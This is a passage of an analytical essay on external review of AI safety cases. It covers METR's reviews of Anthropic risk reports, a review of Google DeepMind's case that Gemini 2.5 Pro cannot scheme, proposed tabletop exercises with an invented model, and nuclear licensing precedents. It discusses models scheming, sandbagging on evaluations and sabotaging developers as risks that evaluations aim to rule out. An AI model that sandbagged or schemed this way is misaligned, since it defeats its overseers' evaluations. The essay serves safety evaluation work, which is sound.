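METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. It published reviews of both versions, listed the objections it had withdrawn, and advised readers to start with the review of the original. Few of the exercises in other industries left as clear a record. SKB's list of 341 responses is longer, but SKB, the developer, wrote it itself.

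### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR sometimes agreed with a conclusion without finding the argument for it adequate. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concerns another document from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show what it was unable to do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

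The key question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the probability at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

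Five of the 16 at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It noted that a company that queries only the alarming answers tends to end up with fewer of them. Anthropic had also counted one of the five as a no even though, as METR learned from private correspondence, that person had never directly answered the question.

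METR also had an objection that did not depend on the survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, so the danger Anthropic was worried about could arrive before full automation.

METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR's confidence in the sabotage report on the same model was also based partly on weeks of uneventful public use.

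Regulators who must decide before a model's release will not have this evidence, and neither would reviewers of a case for a future system. Reviewers of a real model inevitably bring what they already know about it, and they can find it hard to separate their opinion of the model from that of the argument. METR did this well, but only because it graded the two separately. An invented model has no public record, so a mock safety case is a better test of how much the written evidence is worth on its own.

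### Just below a factor of two

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report led to a dispute about one number, its estimate of the speed-up from AI. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up significant but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a true factor above two seemed plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

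The factor mattered because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the policy's threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

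METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Cotra reports that in the same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its policy. Cotra took METR's findings to suggest that Anthropic had already crossed it.

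METR's own estimate shows why a threshold like this invites argument. For the period after October 2025, its main analysis put the improvement in benchmark scores at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Somebody has to decide what that means for a limit of 2:

| Rule for crossing a threshold of 2 | Verdict on 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| The central estimate must be at least 2 | Not crossed |
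| The whole interval must be above 2 | Not crossed |
| Some of the interval must be above 2 | Crossed |

A developer will prefer one of the stricter requirements, and a cautious regulator will prefer the looser one. They would find it much easier to choose a rule if the figures came from an invented company. A short mock safety case could have settled this dispute months earlier, at almost no cost and without anyone disclosing a real training metric.

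### The disputes, sorted

The disagreements between Anthropic and METR fall mostly under two of the five kinds: whether the sub-claims suffice, and whether the evidence supports them.

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Did reviewers need confidential facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it enough to rule out full automation of research? | Whether the sub-claims suffice | No |
| Is AI research a good early indicator for other dangerous fields? | Whether the sub-claims suffice | No |
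| Could the model recognise tests, and would that matter? | Whether the evidence supports the claims | No |
| Had training affected Opus 4's written reasoning? | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Yes |
| Did all 16 employees think the model fell short? | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Yes, to find the missing answer |
| Was the acceleration below a factor of two? | Whether the evidence supports the claims | Yes |
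| Does the argument assume that no other big developer uses Claude heavily? | What system and setting the case covers | No |

The last question comes from the Opus 4.6 report, where one pathway was sabotage inside other AI developers. These developers might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. METR thought the report should state openly that its conclusion would be less secure if such a developer began using Claude at scale.

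The reports and reviews hardly covered how much risk is acceptable or what the top claim should be. Anthropic chose the claim and METR assessed it. This suits a voluntary review, but a regulator would start by asking whether the developer had claimed the right thing, so these reports are poor practice for that conversation.

METR needed confidential facts only where a statement in the report, or one it relied on, was wrong or incomplete. Planting such an error in a mock safety case would test the reviewers but teach nobody about a real company. The disputes that didn't require confidential facts were about whether one claim followed from another, and they would have been much the same for a hypothetical model.

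### Who decides what the public sees

METR could report all this only with Anthropic's permission. A non-disclosure agreement for the pilot let Anthropic check the review before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR considered the small redactions in Anthropic's report reasonable. It could not verify some of what it was told, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

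For the two reviews of the February reports, Anthropic could also veto publication. But it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if one had failed to appear. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no veto. Anthropic still had a veto when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

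Outside reviewers then got much deeper access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". It said that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that it would rather have evaluators study the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

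METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first big result of this arrangement, draws on internal training metrics, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers to speed up. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

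Readers could follow most of the argument in the pilot but less of it by November, when METR saw far more. Some loss like this is probably unavoidable when the most useful evidence about a model is also what a competitor would most like to have, but it does not always happen. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redactions were important to its conclusions.

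In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. She thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify. Other developers and regulators can learn from a dispute only if they can see what it was about. Anyone planning a survey like the 16-person one can learn from METR's published objections to it, but METR's reasons for thinking that Anthropic's research has accelerated are redacted, so they are useful only to those who already trust METR. A mock safety case contains no confidential information, so its organisers can publish the evidence, objections and replies in full.

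### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed a real safety case with almost no help from its developer. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published the case in 2025, arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time in total. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

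It is an inability argument with two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this setting, a misaligned model needs two abilities. It needs to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and it needs at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tests of them.

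If a model needs both stealth and awareness, the developer only has to show that it lacks one of them. With invented figures, a developer that is 90 per cent sure that the model lacks stealth, and independently 90 per cent sure that it lacks awareness, can be 99 per cent sure that it lacks at least one. But both sets of tests could fail for the same reason, such as sandbagging. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the model has both abilities and sandbagged on every test, the figure falls to 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 per cent.

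Barrett and colleagues found problems of nearly every kind in the case, but they praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses. They also thanked Google DeepMind for publishing it, which made the review possible.

The reviewers could not tell how much harm counted as "severe" because the case does not define it. Google DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that until society does, the developer has to say what its argument covers. For their review, they defined severe harm as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

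The reviewers also could not tell which system the case covered. It applies to "internal deployment", which might mean use by some researchers at Google DeepMind or by all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. The case leaves open whether the "model" includes the tools and long-term memory that a company may add to it.

Most awkwardly, the reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and began by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as some safety engineers recommend. That standard was harsh if Phuong and colleagues meant the case only as research. The organiser of a mock safety case can avoid this problem by stating on the first page what decision the case is meant to support.

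### Two accidents as counter-examples

The first step of the argument compares AI models with people. Google DeepMind claims that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. It describes the support for this as threat modelling and examples, but Barrett and colleagues found neither, only a short paragraph that they considered an intuitive analogy.

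They looked for incidents in which ordinary employees had caused severe harm without any stealth, and gave two:

- On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

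Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind could also reply that it meant deliberate sabotage and that both failures were accidents. But its claim, as written, covers any severe harm by people under ordinary oversight, and one clear counterexample refutes it. Google DeepMind would at least have to narrow the claim and find evidence for the narrower version.

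The tests are also much less useful if a model can cause severe harm with less stealth than the best humans have. They may show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is less stealthy than the most skilled humans, but they would not show that it lacks the stealth needed to cause severe harm.

Finding this weakness required no confidential information. A reviewer could have raised the same objection to a fictional case that made the same comparison with employees, and the writer could have fixed the argument before a real decision depended on it.

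### "Moderate" and "weak" evidence

Barrett and colleagues also tried to judge how strongly the test results supported the claims. Under their method, a result supports a claim only if it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

The developer's figures for Heron imply that the low score is about 14 times as likely if the model is incapable as if it is capable. The regulator worries more about sandbagging, and its figures put that ratio below three. The regulator might therefore call the evidence weak even if the developer calls it strong.

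The reviewers did not publish numbers of this sort. They thought the probabilities too subjective, and many of the tests overlapped, so multiplying the results together would have counted some evidence twice. They used words on a five-point scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation":

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| It does not reliably show the ability on Google DeepMind's tests | Moderate | Moderate |
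| It lacks the ability to a degree that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The safety case needs the claims in the second row. The reviewers thought the tests had measured something real, but that the developer had inferred too much from it. The two people who did this part of the work found that it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. They recommended it to other reviewers only if they have time.

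### Three counter-cases

The reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases, each attacking something that the argument depended on.

The reviewers argued that the tests could not support the claim. Google DeepMind had not shown that the model did not sandbag, the tests of situational awareness were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. The reviewers also objected more generally that a model's behavior on particular tasks cannot by itself give enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. This objection would also be hard to answer for most published AI safety case sketches and for Anthropic's reports.

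*Human oversight is not specified well enough to rely on.* The case does not describe in practical terms who would oversee the model or how. The reviewers also thought the analogy with employees was weak, because an AI system can work much faster than a person and its copies can all make the same mistake.

A safety case needs more than product tests. Aircraft and medical devices also require evidence about how the company designed, built and managed them, and the case contains none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feakins and colleagues made the same criticism of the AI literature in general.

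The overlap may be partly due to the reviewers' backgrounds. They approached the case as safety engineers do, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise Assurance 2.0, the method they applied and found successful. Each had read the case freely before applying the method, but the main text does not separate the concerns the method uncovered from those they had already noticed, so it gives little idea of how well a few intelligent readers would have done without the method.

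The reviewers spent much of the four months on work that the developer might already have done. The published case came without an account of the system, the ways it could cause harm or how critical those harms were, so the reviewers had to write their own. They wrote that if they had been in close contact with Google DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. METR, by contrast, could ask Anthropic questions and spent its time on the answers.

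The main text of the review contains no reply from Google DeepMind, so it does not show whether the company would accept the CrowdStrike example, defend its claim about employees or adopt a definition of severe harm. The reviewers described their paper as a first response in what could become several rounds of exchange.

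## Tabletop exercises

Barrett and colleagues spent three months on Google DeepMind's safety case with almost no help from the company. In a tabletop exercise, by contrast, the regulator and the developer sit in the same room and have to answer each other within minutes.

The organisers write a scenario and give every player a role, which is often the player's own job. A facilitator describes the opening situation and asks the players what they would do, but nobody touches real equipment. The facilitator periodically hands out new information, called an inject, which may contradict what the players believed or make their plan unworkable. Afterwards the players review their decisions, and somebody lists the problems and who will fix them.

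In one possible scenario, Heron has been on sale for two months. At nine in the evening, the company's monitoring staff notice a customer asking Heron about the control software of a regional power grid. An hour later, the grid's operator reports a fault that it can't explain. The players may discover that only the chief executive, who is on a long flight, can suspend Heron, and that the regulator's emergency number reaches an office that closes at six.

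This exercise tests who decides what, when, and with which information, while a mock safety case tests whether an argument is good enough to justify a decision. Reviewers could study Heron's safety case for months without finding out about the telephone number, and serious flaws in the case need not stop the players from handling the evening perfectly.

Tabletop exercises can test a safety case's claims about what people will do. Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer taking a dangerous model offline in an emergency, and Clymer and colleagues rely on the developer correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. Bowman's team at Anthropic needed months to learn who would hear about it if a model did something strange. A tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to look for defeaters to claims like these. If the players cannot suspend Heron in time, that casts doubt on the claim. If they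 can, the result is weaker evidence for the claim, because players know that something is about to go wrong.

Some AI exercises already test decisions of this kind. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams act as governments and companies competing to develop advanced AI. In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran exercises in which officials and companies practised responding to a security incident involving AI. A player could do well in either kind of exercise without having to decide whether a developer's evidence is sufficient.

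### Putting a safety case in front of the players

An organiser could combine the two methods by giving the players a mock safety case and asking for a decision. Everyone would receive Heron's file a week before the exercise. At the start, each player would privately write down whether Heron may go on sale and how likely it is to be capable of the attack. With the figures used earlier, the developer would write 1.8 per cent and the regulator 8.1 per cent. Because the limit is 5 per cent, they would disagree about whether Heron may go on sale.

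The facilitator would then hand out two injects. The first contains evidence: a tool that looks for sandbagging has flagged Heron's test runs. Both sides accept that the tool flags half of the models that sandbag and 5 per cent of those that don't. Each player can now update the earlier estimate:

| Step | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is capable, sandbags, scores low and gets flagged | 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.002 | 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 |
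| Heron is capable, tries its best, scores low and gets flagged | 0.0098 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005 | 0.007 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0004 |
| Heron is incapable, scores low and gets flagged | 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.038 | 0.76 × 0.05 = 0.038 |
| Heron is capable, given the low score and the flag | About 6% | About 44% |

Both figures are now above the limit, so both players should refuse to release Heron, even though their estimates are further apart than before. If the developer still wants to sell, it may not really accept the limit, or it may not trust the tool it agreed to trust an hour earlier. Its estimate of sandbagging doesn't explain the choice.

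The second inject adds pressure but no evidence about Heron's abilities. A rival company has launched a similar model, and a minister telephones to ask when Heron will be available. The estimates should not change. If the regulator's estimate falls after the call, the organisers have seen pressure change a judgment about evidence, which they would not see in an ordinary review of a mock safety case. Half of the groups should get the call first, since otherwise the effect of fatigue could be mistaken for the effect of the call.

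Arguments take time to read, which is a practical weakness of the format. The FDA's reviewers needed several rounds of discussion to understand an invented heart lead, and SKB's practice safety case ran to almost 3,000 pages. Players who first see Heron's file on the morning of the exercise will judge it by its summary. The organisers must either write a short case or give players time to study a long one. They must also keep the crisis from taking up the time needed to discuss the argument.

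### Trial runs with four reactors

The closest precedent comes from American nuclear licensing, where "tabletop exercise" had a looser meaning. Reactor companies tried out draft licensing methods on their own designs while NRC staff watched. These exercises did not simulate a crisis or lead to a decision.

The exercises belonged to two projects. The first was the Licensing Modernization Project, led by the utility Southern Company and partly funded by the US Department of Energy. The existing rules suited large reactors cooled by ordinary water, but companies wanted to build reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt. *Implementing NEI 18 04 Process for Xe 100* (Metzroth, 2021) lists the questions these companies faced: which accidents to analyse, how to classify equipment, and how to judge whether a plant has enough layers of protection. *Modernization of Technical Requirements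 for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* (Moe and Afzali, 2020) reports that the project team trained many designers in the new method during tabletop exercises in 2018 and 2019.

Under this method, a designer estimates how often each accident would happen and how much radiation it would release, then plots the results on a chart. A target line allows larger doses only for rarer accidents. One of the worst accidents for the Xe-100, X-energy's gas-cooled reactor, would begin with a broken steam generator tube, followed by further failures. X-energy expected this about once in 100,000 years and estimated a dose of 0.02 rem. Its design goal was 1 rem, the level at which officials would consider sheltering or evacuating people nearby. The company based the dose on an older reactor design because its own design was still at an early stage.

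The second project, the Technology Inclusive Content of Application Project (TICAP), concerned the safety analysis report, the main safety document in a licence application. Southern Company and its partners were drafting guidance on what this report should contain for companies that used the new method. NRC's *Summary of July 30, 2020, Public Meeting to Discuss Technology Inclusive Content* (2020) lists five candidate designs for the exercises. Four exercises took place, and Sebrosky (2021), in *NRC Observations for Technology Inclusive Content of Application Project (TICAP) Tabletop Exercises*, describes what NRC staff made of each:

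| Observed meeting, 2021 | Design | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | X-energy's Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor | Methods of analysis and plant programmes |
| 5 March | GE-Hitachi's Versatile Test Reactor, a sodium-cooled reactor | Layers of protection and classes of equipment |
| 24 March | Westinghouse's eVinci, a very small reactor cooled by heat pipes | Principal design criteria |
| 31 March | TerraPower's Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment | Accidents, classes of equipment and design criteria |

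NRC and Idaho National Laboratory staff saw only part of each exercise. According to Southern Company's *X-energy Xe-100 TICAP Tabletop Exercise Report* (2021), X-energy and the guidance writers did most of the work on the Xe-100 at regular online meetings from November 2020 to February 2021. X-energy drafted parts of two chapters, and the two teams discussed where the guidance was hard to use. The NRC and laboratory staff joined for a single meeting at the end.

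The draft chapters come close to being a mock safety case for a real design. X-energy wrote them as if the reactor were ready for a licence. One passage states that experienced practitioners had peer-reviewed the risk assessment, with the date left blank. Other sections contain only a note that they had not been written yet. Similarly, TerraPower drew its list of accidents from a rough, qualitative assessment but assumed for the exercise that the full method had produced it.

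X-energy had planned to cover the chapters on safety equipment too. But customers needed some of the same staff, and the Department of Energy had just chosen the company for a programme to build demonstration reactors. The NRC received 20 pages of one chapter and two pages of another. AI companies would probably have the same difficulty, since the people who best understand a model's safety evidence are also preparing the next release.

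Sebrosky, a senior project manager at the NRC, told the companies not to treat any staff comment about a design as an NRC review. This made it easier for officials to speak, much as the unofficial status of the British sandboxes did, but it also meant no company learned whether the NRC would license its reactor.

### The disagreements

These exercises left a better record of disagreement than the British sandboxes did. Sebrosky published the NRC staff's observations, and Chisholm, who worked for Southern Company, set out the industry's reply beneath each one in *Consolidated responses to NRC observations on TICAP tabletop exercises* (2021).

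One dispute was about whether to compare averages or high estimates with the target line. Under the guidance, designers were supposed to use the 95th percentile for an accident's frequency and dose, a value with only a 5 per cent chance of being too low, but the Versatile Test Reactor team plotted averages. When the officials questioned this, the people who had written the guidance said averages were right. The two sides exchanged emails the next day but did not settle the question.

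The choice can decide whether a design passes. In an invented example, the dose limit for an accident is 1 rem. The average estimate of the dose is 0.5 rem, but the uncertainty is so large that the 95th percentile is 1.9 rem. (This assumes a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is ten times its median.) The accident is well below the limit if the rule uses the average, but nearly twice the limit if it uses the 95th percentile. Anthropic and METR faced a similar problem when comparing an uncertain estimate with a threshold of two.

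Chisholm replied in May that there may have been a miscommunication, and that the reactor team had provided only averages because it had not yet dealt with the uncertainties. Yet Sebrosky had already pointed out that another appendix of the same report contained 95th percentile values. The exchange suggests that people who write a rule can misapply it when they first see it used, which is a good reason to test a rule before anyone's licence depends on it.

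Designers could select some external hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and storms, by judgment, without estimating how often they occur. The officials asked how anyone could plot such an event on a chart of frequencies, and their question led to a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. Sebrosky (2021), in *Potential Issues to be Discussed During Upcoming Technology Inclusive Content of Application*, notes that the draft guidance required protection only against external hazards that occur more often than once in 10,000 years. Existing NRC guidance for tornadoes and hurricanes used a threshold of once in 10 million years, a thousandfold difference. Chisholm replied that the risk calculation would still include rarer events, and that those with an estimated frequency above once in two million years could appear on the chart, which reduces the gap somewhat.

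The longest-running argument was about what to put in the safety analysis report and what to keep in the company's internal records. NRC staff can inspect internal records during an audit, but the report is part of the basis for the licence, and the company must follow a formal process to change it. The officials wanted the report to include reliability targets for safety equipment, which the industry's draft left out. Sebrosky also asked whether the report would have to include information that officials had seen in an audit and relied on for a safety finding.

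The same question would arise with Heron. Suppose its safety case states that an outside team trained the model for six weeks, but the details of the training are only in the company's files. If the company trains the next version with a weaker method, whether it has broken a commitment may depend on which document described the original method. None of the published AI sketches discussed so far covers this in much detail, and participants in an exercise with sample text would quickly run into it.

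In the eVinci exercise, Westinghouse proposed three principal design criteria, the basic requirements a reactor must meet. It derived them from the reactor's safety functions, such as removing heat. The officials objected that the regulations also require criteria for how a company makes, builds and tests its equipment. Chisholm replied that the guidance team was "not fully aligned" with this comment. In the terms used earlier, the officials and the guidance team disagreed about whether the sub-claims were sufficient.

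The industry called its argument an "affirmative safety case", and NRC staff asked for a definition after the first exercise. The NRC did not use the term "safety case" in licensing, which Sebrosky listed in April as a high-priority problem. Sebrosky wanted agreement on what a safety case is and is not. American officials may also need to agree on what the term means before they judge AI safety cases.

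### Three years from exercise to guidance

Some changes came quickly. After the Xe-100 meeting, the officials said they could ask better questions if they always had access to the current draft. The industry gave them access on 3 March, two days before the next exercise. X-energy learned that a flow chart it had taken from a draft topical report was too detailed and confused readers.

The clearest change to the guidance came from the Versatile Test Reactor exercise. The draft asked for an "Integrated" summary of the reactor's layers of protection but did not explain what to put in it. The reactor team doubted it needed one, since the information was elsewhere in its report. The officials replied that without a summary, the reviewer would have to piece the argument together. Chisholm reported that the writers had expanded this part of the guidance because of the exercise. They added references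 to sections 5.9.2 and 5.9.4 of the underlying method, though the officials had mainly asked about the criteria in section 5.9.3. Chisholm said further changes were coming.

The harder questions went to a series of public workshops. Sebrosky's list for these had 23 topics, six of which the industry had suggested because of the NRC's comments on the exercises. Most of the others concerned the wording of the draft guidance, and officials could have raised many of them just by reading it. The staff had attended the exercises before they wrote the list, so the exercises may have prompted some of these topics too. Still, the list suggests that an organiser should ask for written comments on a mock safety case first, and save the meeting for questions that people cannot answer alone.

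The staff again wanted sample text for the workshops, warning that without it the two sides might struggle to agree on how much detail an application needs. Even so, the first workshop did not settle where reliability targets belong, which the NRC recorded as one of two topics that needed more discussion.

The industry finished its guidance in February 2022, and the NRC endorsed it in March 2024, with many clarifications and additions. NRC's *Guidance for a Technology-Inclusive Content-of-Application Methodology to Inform the Licensing Basis* (2024) shows how some of the disputes ended:

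- *Design criteria.* The final guidance has two tiers of criteria, one for the main safety functions and another for more specific performance. The NRC accepted this, but required the criteria to cover a second, less critical class of equipment as well. An applicant who wants narrower criteria may need an exemption.
- *Fuel.* In 2021, the staff had complained that the draft did not mention how a company shows that its fuel will perform as expected. The NRC added this to the contents of the report.
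- *"Safety case".* The NRC told applicants to avoid the term and keep to "safety analysis" and "licensing basis", so as to prevent "confusion and potential unforeseen consequences".

The exercises were only partly responsible for these results, because the workshops and public comments came in between. But the exercises did expose the dispute over design criteria three years before the NRC settled it, when no company had an application that depended on the outcome.

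Three years is also a long time in AI development. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in about nine months. If AI regulators took three years to turn an exercise into guidance, the models in the exercise would be several generations old. Regulators could instead publish the disagreements within weeks, as the NRC did with its observations, and let developers respond before anyone writes a final rule.

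### Satisfied participants and better decisions

X-energy called its exercise "a valuable experience for the licensing and analysis teams". There is no reason to doubt that the company found it valuable, but that doesn't show that its staff became better at writing an application or that NRC staff became better at judging one.

The eVinci exercise shows how much such a verdict depends on who gives it. Sebrosky wrote that the exercise "did not fully accomplish its goal" because Westinghouse presented no sample text, and the officials could not read the eVinci material before or after the meeting. Chisholm maintained that it did, since the participants had explored how to explain the design criteria. A survey of only Westinghouse and the guidance writers might have recorded a success.

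Southern Company also had a reason to want satisfied participants, because one of its three aims for the exercises was to improve stakeholders' confidence in the guidance so that the NRC would endorse it. An exercise can meet an aim like this and still make safety worse, if it leaves everybody more comfortable with a bad method. The second British sandbox had a similar bias.

An exercise can raise participants' confidence without improving their skill. For example, a developer's staff might try to predict whether a regulator would accept each of twenty pieces of evidence about Heron. Before the exercise, they expect to get twelve right, and they do. Afterwards, they expect to get eighteen right but still get twelve. They would report in a questionnaire that the exercise had greatly improved their understanding of the regulator, when it had made them more likely to spend six months collecting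 the wrong evidence.

An organiser can check for this with little effort. The regulator's staff would mark the twenty items privately before the discussion, and the developer's staff would predict those marks before and after it. A second group from the developer would read the same file but not take part in the exercise. A few months later, both groups would predict the regulator's marks on a new invented model. If the participants' predictions were more accurate than the readers', the exercise taught them something the file alone did not. The reactor exercises included no such test, so their best evidence of learning is the changes the writers say they made to the guidance. Outsiders cannot fully check these changes because, as Southern Company notes, the early draft that X-energy worked from is not public.

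## Studies of whether reviewers of a safety case agree

A developer can learn to predict a regulator's marks only if they depend on more than which official gives them. Suppose two officials at the same agency, working separately, would reject different items from the twenty about Heron. A developer that had studied the first official would know little about the second. Mock safety cases have the same problem. When a developer and a regulator reach different verdicts, we can conclude that their standards differ only if they disagree more than reviewers who share a standard do. Insurers had far more disagreement of this second kind than they expected, and few researchers have looked for it among people who judge safety cases.

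### Two readers of three real cases

The closest study is *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006). They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two team members independently read each argument, marked any reasoning they considered faulty and noted why. They then merged their lists and decided which marked passages contained fallacies.

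| Safety case | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Different faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2, after they dropped one |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

In the first case, the two reviewers agreed on only 4 of the 29 faults they found. Part of the disagreement comes from how they counted, because the argument used one weak inference about 15 times, and B marked every instance while A marked only the first few. But if that inference counts once, they found 15 different faults and agreed on one or two, so the agreement is no better. Each also marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with no overlap.

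They agreed more about the larger questions. Both thought the waste case was the most convincing, and both noticed a serious omission in the whole-airspace arguments, which don't cover what happens when an aircraft crosses from one controller's region into another's.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, A found 4 of B's 8 faults, or half. If A found half of all the faults, A's list of 10 implies a total of about 20. The two lists together had 14, so both reviewers missed about six. This assumes that every fault was equally easy to find. If the shared faults were the obvious ones, both reviewers missed more than six.

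Greenwell and colleagues called the disparity significant, but they did not set out to measure consistency. They also expected to find many fallacies, which gave them a reason to see fallacies. They did not calculate an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. For example, two reviewers who each accept 80 of 100 sub-claims would agree on about 68 by chance. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100. Nobody can calculate kappa for the three safety cases, because the reviewers marked faults in running text and did not give a verdict on each claim. The organiser of a mock safety case can avoid this problem by giving every reviewer the same numbered list of claims to judge.

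Reviewers may also disagree with themselves. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski with 31 master's students. The students rated on a five-point scale how far they trusted the conclusions of short arguments, and rated some of them twice. The typical difference between a student's first and second rating was between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the type of argument. (This is a root-mean-square figure, which gives extra weight to large differences.)

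Two reviewers with identical standards and this much inconsistency would typically differ by the same amount. If a regulator rates Heron's evidence one point lower than the developer does, that alone is weak evidence that their standards differ. Experienced assessors may be more consistent than students, but that would need to be tested.

Two NASA-funded reviews do not fill this gap. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases (a broader term that includes safety cases) and surveyed ways of evaluating them. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), their second review, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), relies entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. It collects seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive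 than conventional methods alone and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli and co-authors consider these claims too broad to test easily.

They also explain that experiments are rare because assuring a real system is expensive, and managers are unlikely to pay for it twice so that researchers can compare the results. A mock safety case is much cheaper to duplicate. An organiser could send Heron's file to ten reviewers for little more than the cost of their time.

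### The charge of confirmation bias

Adding reviewers helps if they miss different faults at random, but much less if they share a bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of safety cases on this point, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful evidence favourably, and a reviewer who starts from that argument may do the same.

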